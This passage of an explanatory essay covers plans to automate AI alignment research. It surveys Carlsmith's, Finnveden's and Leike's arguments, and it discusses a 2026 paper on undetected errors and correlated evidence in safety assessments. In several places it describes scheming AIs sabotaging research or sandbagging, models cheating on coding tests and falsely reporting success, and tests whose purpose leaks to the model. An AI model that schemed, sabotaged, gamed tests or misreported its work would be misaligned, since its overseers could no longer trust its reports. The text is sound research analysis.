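He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher standard for it. His version safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that standard, so building an alignment MVP can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might manage to build the MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence without AI help.

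This shows that the indirect route is at least as feasible as the direct one, but both might fail. Much depends on how the difficulty divides between the two stages. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to do the research would already have to be fully aligned, which puts nearly all the difficulty in the first stage. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own, because it would be harder to supervise and confine, more likely to scheme, and better at misleading its testers.

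### Judging the research and judging the researcher

A job is much easier to automate if people can tell when the AI is doing it well, partly because they can train the AI on their judgements. Even an AI that is not scheming may play to its reviewers' biases, cheat on a test, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. Leike and Wentworth had argued mainly about whether people could judge research by examining it, but Carlsmith points out that people can also examine the process that produced it.

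Someone who cannot follow string theory may still trust a textbook on it because of its authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most judgements combine this kind of evidence about the source with an assessment of the content itself. A detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi may believe it partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could invent one easily. A manager may be able to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so the manager's review is good enough only if there are other reasons to trust the employee.

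Some of these reasons to trust an AI could come from experiments on its behaviour. If people can check answers to physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would give them some reason to trust it on the third. Other reasons could come from looking inside the model. If researchers could see that it was trying its hardest to do good work, they could put some trust in results they couldn't check.

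This partly answers Wentworth's worry about convincing but wrong proposals. Reviewers who sometimes make mistakes are much safer with an author who makes honest errors than with one who looks for errors they will miss. But a schemer could do well at both levels of physics and then cheat on the third, so evidence about the process is only as good as people's ability to rule out scheming.

### Empirical research first

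Carlsmith wants to start by automating the alignment research that is easier to judge. Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a metric, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Capability research has many such metrics, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks.

Much alignment research is closer to ordinary science. Researchers have to interpret an experiment and decide what to try next, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments. In more mathematical work, they can check proofs. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of research, and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to automate similar research in fields such as biology.

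He is more worried about "conceptual" research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. Examples include describing how a future AI might cause a catastrophe and proposing a method that nobody can yet test. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance in the usual sense, but it does not count by his definition because people could test its predictions.

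Carlsmith would use automated empirical research to make conceptual research easier to judge. A large workforce of AI researchers could compare methods of scalable oversight, study how models behave on tasks nobody can check, examine models' internal workings, and look for signs of scheming. People could then use the best methods to decide how far to trust an AI's conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without any major advance that can't be tested. If they needed AI to make such advances first, that AI would have to be weaker than an alignment MVP.

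A commenter thought he underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10, for how long neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) take to be reabsorbed. The experiment that produced the shorter time had probably measured how quickly the chemicals left the gap between the cells instead. Someone who trusted only experiments might repeat both, get the same results and conclude that biology is complicated, without realizing that the experiments measured different things.

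Carlsmith replied that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that people could test it once an AI suggested it. The commenter answered that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. This seriously limits the plan, because empirical research could produce many sound results without showing that together they are enough to make a superintelligence safe. Carlsmith accepts that the final safety argument will be at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk.

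He also thinks other sciences offer only limited reassurance. If an AI's mistake ruins an attempt to train a more capable model, the company can try again, but a mistake in a safety argument might be fatal. Companies might also automate capability research well before biology, in which case the methods developed for biology would arrive too late.

### How Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail

Developers might build an alignment MVP and still fail. They might have too little time left, or give it too little computing power and too few staff. Even unlimited research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough.

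They might also never get an alignment MVP. Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from. Making AI good at a particular job takes a lot of tedious engineering, which companies may not bother to do. Carlsmith considers these practical problems extremely serious and says he has no clever answer.

Carlsmith does expect somebody to have an AI capable of the research before people lose control, because an AI able to take over would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the best humans. It would eventually need to do that research to make its own successors share its goals. A commenter suggested that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible but did not think it the most likely case. Yudkowsky had feared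 that research ability would bring dangerous abilities with it, but the commenter's example suggests that the dangerous abilities could come first.

A capable AI might also scheme, either by sabotaging its research or by holding back its best work. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing models were very unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AIs able to do the research might not scheme either, especially if they came soon and resembled existing ones. If they did scheme, people might be able to detect it and train it away. As a last resort, people could use scheming AIs for research that can be checked very thoroughly, while preventing the AIs from escaping or manipulating anyone. He calls this scary and would want it to be temporary. This approach would suit empirical research much better than conceptual research.

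Carlsmith grants Yudkowsky's point that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science, including human psychology and computer security. But models already learn about these subjects from the internet, so he thinks the added risk is worth taking. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to keep the AI ignorant, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who was worried about a powerful mind working on such subjects at length.

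### What a small lead could buy

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 how much alignment research a cautious group could do with a small lead over its competitors. In his model, the group advances as fast as they do until going further would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover. It then stops all capability research and puts its AI to work on alignment until the others catch up. He made these assumptions:

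- The group trained its model for a year on a quarter of the computing power of all the AI chips in the world in early 2023.
- On the same chips, copies of the model can together produce about 20 million tokens per second.
- Each copy produces about 50 tokens per second.
- A hundred tokens contribute as much to alignment as a human researcher does in one second, and ten copies can divide them up, producing ten tokens each.

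Together, ten copies would therefore do research five times as fast as a person. They would also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so they would do 15 months of a person's work in a month. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would provide the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months.

His assumptions imply a larger total. Generating 20 million tokens per second is enough for 400,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, or 40,000 teams of ten. He seems to have included the longer working day in the speed but not in the total. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in his last assumption, which he said he had "more-or-less made up". If a second of research took 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the group would get only a tenth as much work. But he also estimated that a model trained with 1,000 times the computing power, over four months instead of a year, would provide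 about 100 times as many researchers.

This workforce is very large, but with a three-month lead, each AI researcher would have less than four years to think. Arbital's fifty uploads were so powerful because each would have 2,500 years. The plan therefore works best if people can divide alignment into many projects that run in parallel.

Finnveden listed other weaknesses. A thief who copied the model would wipe out the lead at once. The group might need to pay for training by selling access to its AI, which could reveal how it had built the model. It would also have to recognise when to stop, and then do so while its technology was extremely valuable. He thought superintelligence would be only months or years away by the time AI could make alignment research more than three times faster. He called it "fundamentally scary" to depend on automated research in that situation, and thought it would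 be much safer if all developers slowed down together.

### The work that stays human

Finnveden also warned that human supervision might hold the AI researchers back. A simple formula shows by how much. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, while people do the rest at their usual speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes the human and AI parts cannot happen at the same time. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, the remaining 20% still takes as long as before, and the whole project runs only 4.8 times faster.

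| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

Faster AI hardly helps once people have become the bottleneck. If AI does 80% of the work, making it infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.8 times to 5, while automating another 15% of the work would more than triple the speed-up. This is why Leike wanted AI to do at least 99% of the tasks.

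The formula also shows how alignment research could fall behind even if AI helped it a great deal. If AI did 95% of capability research but only 80% of alignment research, the speedup in capability research would be about three and a half times as large. Such a gap is plausible because more of alignment research depends on human judgement. Long experiments would slow both fields.

Carlsmith suggests that people could review the research as it proceeds and step in only when they find a problem, so the AI would not have to wait for them. But an AI working at 100 times human speed would do more than eight years' worth of research during a month-long review. If the reviewers found a serious flaw at the end, much of that research might depend on the flawed work.

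Researchers could also choose projects that need less human work, such as those consisting of many cheap experiments. This would increase the speed-up, but it could lead the field to favour work that AI can do quickly over work that alignment requires.

### Research that helps both sides

Much alignment research consists of writing and debugging code, using computing power and finding good training data. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that these tasks are typical of machine-learning engineering. An AI that can do them for an alignment team can also do them for a capability team. Leike conceded in 2022 that it might even help the capability team more.

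In his interview with Filan, Leike raised a difficulty with automating only the work specific to alignment, which is that there may not be much of it if alignment and capability research are so similar. He thought there was a lot, because alignment was still so "vague and confusing", and experts disagreed so much about what to do next, that help with choosing a direction would have a large effect. But this disagreement also makes it hard to tell whether an AI has chosen well, so the work that would help alignment most relative to capabilities is some of the hardest to automate reliably.

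Successful alignment research can also speed up capability research. The best-known example is training on human feedback, which alignment researchers helped develop. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The technique also helped make ChatGPT popular, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into AI.

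The overlap has some advantages for safety, because a company that wants AI to do capability research also needs to stop it from cheating and flattering its users. Carlsmith expects such problems to slow capability research until companies solve them, and the solutions to help alignment researchers too. This applies less if AI systems are scheming, because a schemer might work honestly on capabilities and sabotage only the safety research.

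A sceptic argued to Christiano that AI would have to be more useful for alignment than for building something dangerous. Christiano replied that his position did not require this. He thought AI could automate both his own job and those of capability researchers, and that it was reasonable to want aligned AI to speed up good developments at the same rate as dangerous technology.

Speeding up alignment and capability research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at the present pace alignment would take another 30 years and dangerous superintelligence another 20. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment would take three years and superintelligence two, so alignment would still come too late. If alignment would have taken only 15 years, it would still come first, but by six months instead of five years. Governments would also have less time to respond,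 since legislation and international negotiations might not speed up nearly as much. Christiano's answer is therefore enough if alignment is already on course to arrive in time. He was also discussing what people should want from AI they had already aligned, which assumes success at the stage that worried Yudkowsky most.

### Is capability research easier to automate?

A commenter on Carlsmith's second essay argued that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. A company can measure progress in capabilities by its revenue, but progress in alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Capability researchers can also recover from their failures. The commenter concluded that society would need laws or social pressure to slow down the least worried developers, who would otherwise press ahead. Carlsmith basically agreed that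 capability research could very possibly be easier to automate, and he considered restraint extremely important even if automated alignment research worked.

Another critic denied that a safety loop exists in the same sense as the capability loop, and argued that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage and that each advance in capabilities is likely to widen the gap. A defender of automation answered with the example of a company whose AIs are almost perfectly aligned and slightly better than the best human experts. The AIs work at 50 times human speed and supply about 3 million years of labour per year. If the company spent 20% of its resources on safety and 80% on capabilities, it would do as much safety work in two months as 10,000 top experts do in about eight years. The defender thought this would probably be enough, unless AI was improving very fast or alignment was very difficult.

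The critic replied that the example assumed its conclusion by starting with aligned AIs. The defender did not take alignment for granted, and put the chance that such systems would scheme by default at about 40%. The example still shows that safety research doesn't need an equal share of the labour if the total is large enough. But it leaves out the hardest step, getting the first trustworthy AI researchers.

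### Automation that still needs people

Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from a "hand-off", in which people no longer do anything useful to keep the research safe or good. With an alignment MVP, they might still supervise. One commenter objected that if the process still needs people, it is not automated, and computing power alone cannot quickly produce large amounts of alignment research. Like Leike, Carlsmith had suggested giving AIs short, limited tasks. The commenter pointed out that somebody still has to make sure the pieces form a workable plan, and that this is one of the tasks an alignment MVP is supposed to do.

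Carlsmith repeated that supervision need not delay the research. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would have to be ready for a hand-off and able to pursue long-term plans, but he did not think this changed his analysis much. These requirements do make the safety condition harder to meet, because an AI that plans far ahead has more of the abilities that scheming requires.

### Would companies spend AI labour on alignment?

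Even a company with trustworthy AI researchers might use most of them to build better products. The defender's example assumed that 20% of resources would go to safety. With 1%, the same two months would produce the work of about 500 experts, instead of 10,000, over eight years.

In a discussion with a more pessimistic researcher, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk appeared. The other researcher expected between 1% and 5%, and also doubted that money and time would easily produce useful research. The forecasts differ because the two researchers expect companies to respond differently to evidence of danger. Carlsmith lists inadequate investment among his main practical worries. Automated research could produce clearer evidence of danger, which might persuade companies to spend more or slow down.

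### Does the plan concede defeat?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, objects to the plan itself. He argues that a company planning to have AI solve alignment is admitting that it does not expect to solve the problem itself. It does not know how hard the problem is, only that it seems too hard for its own researchers. It would rely on a method nobody has used for this purpose, and if the method fails, everyone could die. Dickens thinks no company should accept this as a basis for building ever more powerful AI.

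Connor Leahy and colleagues made a related criticism in 2024, which Carlsmith quotes. They called the plan an "ordering error", arguing that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. In their view, such plans assume that alignment gets solved along the way without explaining how.

Carlsmith rejects the suggestion that people shirk their duty by having AI do their "alignment homework". Hardly anyone complains about AI doing capability research or cancer research. If AI becomes better than humans at most work, he sees no reason in principle to make an exception for alignment. He also finds the main alternatives no more comforting: hoping that the problem is easy or that powerful AI is still far off, trying to arrange a long global pause, or using AI to develop uploaded human minds and having them do the research.

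This is a good defence of using AI for alignment if powerful AI is coming anyway. But Dickens's objection concerns the decision to build it, and the usefulness of AI labour doesn't show that a company is entitled to take the risk. Carlsmith acknowledges that the plan could give developers an excuse to push ahead with dangerous AI, or make them complacent about the work people still have to do. Dickens's objection is strongest against a company that would have stopped if it hadn't been counting on AI to solve the problem.

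## May 2026: How automated research could be wrong without anyone noticing

In May 2026, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that people could wrongly conclude that AI had solved alignment, even if none of the AI systems involved was scheming. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could collect a large body of convincing research, conclude from it that its next system was safe, and deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

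Wentworth worried mostly that people would accept a bad proposal. Bowkis and his co-authors share that worry, and they also worry that people could draw the wrong conclusion from the research as a whole even if every piece of it were sound.

### Each agent helps to assess the next

The paper models AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Their work ends in an "overall safety assessment", which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not a schemer, and it works best if the steps in capability are small enough for each agent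 to manage the research its successor needs.

An overall safety assessment might be a formal argument, a risk report or just one person's judgement. Whatever its form, it has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If a company made a hundred calibrated assessments that each gave a 1% chance of scheming, about one of the hundred agents would be a schemer. If the new agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

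The paper's definition of scheming excludes agents that only cheat on a single test and agents that have learned to write what reviewers like to read, so an agent can produce bad research without scheming.

The paper is about people who fail but believe they have succeeded. It sets aside two other ways the programme could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or people and agents together might find no way to align the next agent. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed, and could stop.

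### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and tasks people misjudge

The argument uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

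Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but anyone can see whether an AI has got it right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. If people all err in the same direction, asking more of them will not cancel out the errors.

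| Task | Is there a clear test of success? | Can people reliably judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising a bus in a photograph | No | Yes |
| Deciding what tests of one model imply about a much more capable one | No | No |
| Combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk | No | No |
| Choosing which lines of research to pursue | No | No |

Alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than capability research because alignment researchers can't directly measure what they care about. A capability researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful AI would do serious harm if it could, but can't test this by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals inside the neural network, and weaker models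 they deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about what a powerful AI would do.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a case of this kind. Google DeepMind had used proxy tasks to argue that an AI lacked certain dangerous abilities. Barrett and colleagues found that the evidence only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, such as that the AI did not have the stealth of a top human in conditions that matter for deployment. The argument also had not defined "stealth" adequately.

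In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin, a colleague of the four at the institute, explains the difference between the two fields as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company could train an AI to make money in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally to raise the value of a whole business by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but a reckless company could survive even the last experiment and learn from it. Even vague work, such as writing a statement of company culture, eventually affects profits. For alignment, the direct experiment is to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe, while the safe substitute is to ask people whether the research looks good. Griffin leaves open whether there are useful tasks between these extremes, but he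 thinks automated alignment research's ability to keep up depends largely on whether they exist.

Even research that people are good at judging, where Carlsmith proposed starting, involves fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. A commenter on Leike's January essay had made a similar point about software, that a model writing a large program makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, and nobody has time to check them all.

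In the early stages, people would still make the most important judgements. They would choose the targets, decide whether a result holds outside the experiment, and ask whether a model had improved or had just learned to score well. Later, the agents would invent the concepts and metrics and write the assessments themselves, in terms their readers might find less and less familiar. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at this stage to a funding body that reads reports on research it has paid for.

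### Why an AI's errors may be harder to catch

An AI trained on flawed judgements will learn the flaws, and the people who review its work will tend to miss the same errors they missed when they trained it. Models already make many mistakes on hard tasks. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. People can currently catch most errors like these. Both figures come from tasks where the honest answer was "I failed", but that may often be the honest answer in alignment research too.

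Human researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find:

1. Developers train AI systems to win human approval, more intensively than any career trains a scientist, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers overlook.
2. AI systems make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
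3. Copies of a model share their weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), their training data and their training methods, so they tend to be wrong about the same things.
4. A much larger body of research contains more errors in total and more hidden connections between results, and reviewers may have to hurry.
5. A method for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments or concepts that no human can follow.

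For the second reason, they imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This is trivial to fix once somebody has thought of it, so strange mistakes are dangerous mainly when nobody has seen them before. But models can also detect who wrote a text from very slight clues, and a test might reveal its purpose through a channel that no reviewer would examine.

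The reasons apply at different times. Volume and shared blind spots are already a concern when a company has thousands of copies of one model doing research. The company could reduce the overlap in blind spots by using models from several developers, though these would still have learned from much of the same text. Arguments that people can't follow become a problem only for agents well beyond human level, and Leike's plan is to stop short of that and let a human-level researcher take over. The first reason is essentially Wentworth's point about selecting for what impresses the reviewers, and both matter in proportion to how much training rewards approval on tasks that people judge badly.

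Errors could also compound. People currently invent the metrics, and agents try to improve the scores. If agents invented the metrics as well, a subtle flaw in one metric would affect all the later research that relied on it.

### Why trial and error may not correct them

Scientists have often judged badly and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. Physics progressed despite such mistakes because people kept building on hypotheses until the false ones failed. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively.

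Developers may not discover a mistake in alignment research until they deploy a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, which is a version of Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that developers will not get a second try.

This conclusion is too strong for the early links of the chain. If Agent 1 is misaligned but too weak to do much harm, people can learn from the mistake, and the paper itself says that researchers can test their methods on models below human level. Trial and error fails once an agent can both cause a disaster and hide that it might. How much people can learn before then depends on whether agents change gradually enough for lessons from one to hold for the next. Griffin lists this among the main points of disagreement. One commenter on his note found it reassuring that AI had so far improved rapidly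 but smoothly, with ever smaller gaps between models.

Human alignment researchers also do little to check one another's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He was the only assessor, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. Automation could improve on this record because agents can easily repeat experiments. If the same model repeated an experiment, it would catch a slip in the code but would be less likely to catch an assumption that both copies of the model share.

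### Five tests with one flaw

Second, an assessment can fail even if no single piece of research contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Treated as independent evidence, the papers are strongly reassuring. But all ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, for instance that a model acts out one of the characters it learned from its training text. If that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value as evidence.

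Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not. An aligned model always passes a certain kind of test, and a scheming model passes it one time in three. The model takes five of these tests and passes them all. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all five only once in 3⁵ = 243 attempts, so the chance that the model is scheming is 1 in 244, or about 0.4%.

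Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests share a flaw that lets any model pass. A scheming model can get through because the flaw exists or, if it doesn't, by luck:

chance that a scheming model passes all five = 0.1 + (0.9 × 1/243) ≈ 0.104

An aligned model still passes every time, so the chance that a model with five passes is scheming is 0.104 ÷ 1.104, or about 9%. That is more than twenty times as high as before, even though the test results are the same.

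| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

More tests of the same kind soon stop helping much. A sixth pass would lower the risk only from 9.4% to 9.2%. Passing a sixth test that was no harder but did not share the flaw would lower it to 3.3%. After the first few tests, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on how likely a shared flaw is, and the test results provide little evidence about that.

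Some connections between papers are easy for people to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are much harder to find, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so comparing papers in pairs would not reveal every link. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed agents lacked, all of those papers could fail at once. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

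Safety engineers have also met this problem. They support a claim with several separate lines of argument, and they know that different kinds of evidence do not always give independent support, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing one of their tools, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which uncertainties depend on which others. The diagram helps only with dependencies that somebody has thought to include.

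A commenter on the paper gave the example of the models banks used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. Each calculation was reasonable given the data, but the overall position was disastrously wrong once prices fell. The commenter doubted that any better way of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the framework that determined what counted as evidence. If the commenter is right, the paper's remedies may not go far enough.

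### Two ways to train better judgement

If human approval is an unreliable guide on hard-to-supervise tasks, developers cannot simply train agents on it. Bowkis and colleagues examine two alternatives.

One approach is to train an agent on easier tasks and rely on its skill carrying over to harder ones, which researchers call generalisation. In the paper's example, the real goal is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because developers can score the predictions automatically. An agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do, and might then design good experiments too. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing. And if people cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one, they cannot check whether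 the skill carried over.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that models' good writing is evidence, as some people suggest, that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement everywhere. They argue that people can judge writing even though it is a fuzzy task, so developers could train models on human reactions to it. Success at writing is therefore little evidence about tasks that people misjudge. They are less worried about whether skills carry over from training to real use, because developers can keep training a model on the work it does after release.

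To rely on generalisation, people would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a way to evaluate the difficult task itself. Scalable oversight, the other remedy, aims to provide the second. Simple improvements include choosing and training judges carefully, and designing software that points reviewers to the decisions that matter. The authors doubt that these will be enough, because human judgement has limits that no interface can remove. More ambitious schemes divide a hard question into easier ones, have people answer those, and combine the answers. In debate, for example, the AIs argue until their dispute comes down to one point that a person can settle.

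The smaller questions may still be too hard. One might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Experts could disagree about this, but most existing methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

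Combining the answers is another obstacle. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if every step is valid the conclusion follows, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the five-test example, people could answer every smaller question correctly ("Did the model pass this test?" "How often would a schemer pass it?") and still get 0.4% instead of 9%. The paper identifies no existing scheme that deals with this satisfactorily.

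One proposal is to have agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that carry most of its information. Developers could score the result by whether another agent, given only the condensed version, could predict the original research's conclusions. People would have less to read and fewer connections to keep track of. But an agent could score well by reproducing the original conclusions even if they were wrong.

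### Replies from people who favour automation

Three months after the paper appeared, Chen, Wen and Kirchner responded to it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which reports on AI agents that looked for ways to reduce known faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. They considered this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix succeeds, whereas Bowkis and colleagues had worried about relying on fallible human judgment. This is a good response for faults that people already know how to measure, although another AI grades the answers on some of the benchmarks. The full version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that its benchmarks are only proxies for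 how a model behaves in real use. Someone still has to judge what a better score means for the safety of the next agent.

Leike anticipated part of the paper in *Alignment is not solved*, a defence of automation published four months earlier. He suggested that where researchers have no good metric, they can write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. He also observed that decisions requiring research taste took up only a very small part of his team's time, so automating everything else would help a great deal. Bowkis and colleagues could accept this, because how long a decision takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it. For example, a company might take only an afternoon to decide whether to trust an assessment.

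Another reply is that people will notice the problem and allow for it. A commenter on the paper expected researchers to know that much AI-generated work was bad without knowing which parts, and so to give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would be wasted effort, with overconfidence a smaller risk. In the example of the five tests, reviewers who allow for a 10% chance of a shared flaw learn less than they hoped, but they arrive at the correct figure of 9% and can refuse to deploy the model.

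Careful researchers would probably behave this way, but heavily discounted research may not settle the question before a competitor goes ahead. They would also have to discount by roughly the right amount. Reviewers who allowed for a 1% chance of a flaw when the true chance was 10% would estimate the risk at 1.4% instead of 9.4%. Replying to the commenter, another researcher described trying to build software to help people decide how far to trust such work. It displayed each project's hypothesis, a script for repeating the experiment, and any data or assumptions the project shared with others. No version had yet been useful enough to replace the researcher's usual way of working.

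An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought the paper overstated how much of the work can't be supervised. Engineers in that field can measure whether they have tested a system in every kind of situation they consider relevant, and they have methods for finding kinds they missed. Many failures, once found, can be checked for routinely. The engineer conceded that these methods don't address correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are systems that behave differently because they are being measured. Those are also the cases an assessment of scheming is meant to cover.

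Another commenter questioned whether the paper had described the right programme. Many people who hope to automate alignment research imagine AI working out a complete theory of alignment, compressing centuries of human work into years, rather than running a series of safety tests on successive models. People would still have to judge whether such a theory held for a real system. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, also has some hope for theory. He has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that is investing heavily in automation and expects theory to help it decide which lines of automated research are promising. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies' plans might work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will.

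Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, had taken a similar position in November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he called automating alignment research "a very good plan" but did not think it excused people from working on the hard parts themselves. Unless they do, he argued, they will not know what they are asking the AI for and cannot tell it how well it is doing. He also suggested that tools that read a model's internal workings might still provide feedback when people can no longer judge its behaviour. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it is not clear that it gets better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. Researchers could try out the tools on models they had deliberately made misaligned, where they know the right answer. They would then have to judge whether the tools also worked on a model that had become misaligned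 by itself, which is another hard-to-supervise task, though perhaps an easier one.

The paper shows that undetected error is possible and gives reasons to expect it, but does not estimate how often it would happen. It proposes experiments that could help answer that question. In one, a team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. Others would give agents the notes and code from a finished project whose results came too late to be in their training data, and compare how the agents continue it with what the human researchers did. Researchers could also use tasks that experts can judge but laypeople cannot to measure how much each method of oversight helps the laypeople. By the autumn of 2026, researchers had begun to measure the research judgement of AI models directly.

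## 2026: Experiments in which AI systems did alignment research

Ngo, Yudkowsky and Leike had argued about automated researchers before any existed. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of AI agents at Anthropic had done far better on an open alignment problem in five days than two human researchers had in seven.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

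The problem is weak-to-strong supervision. People who oversee an AI more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback, and they want it to learn what they meant instead of copying their mistakes. Researchers can't yet test this with superhuman AI, so they use a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student.

In the usual set-up, which EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, describes in a blog post, researchers train the small model on a task and have it label new examples. They then train the larger model on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they train another copy of it on the correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

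performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the larger model gets 80% after training on correct answers. A student that gets 65% has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

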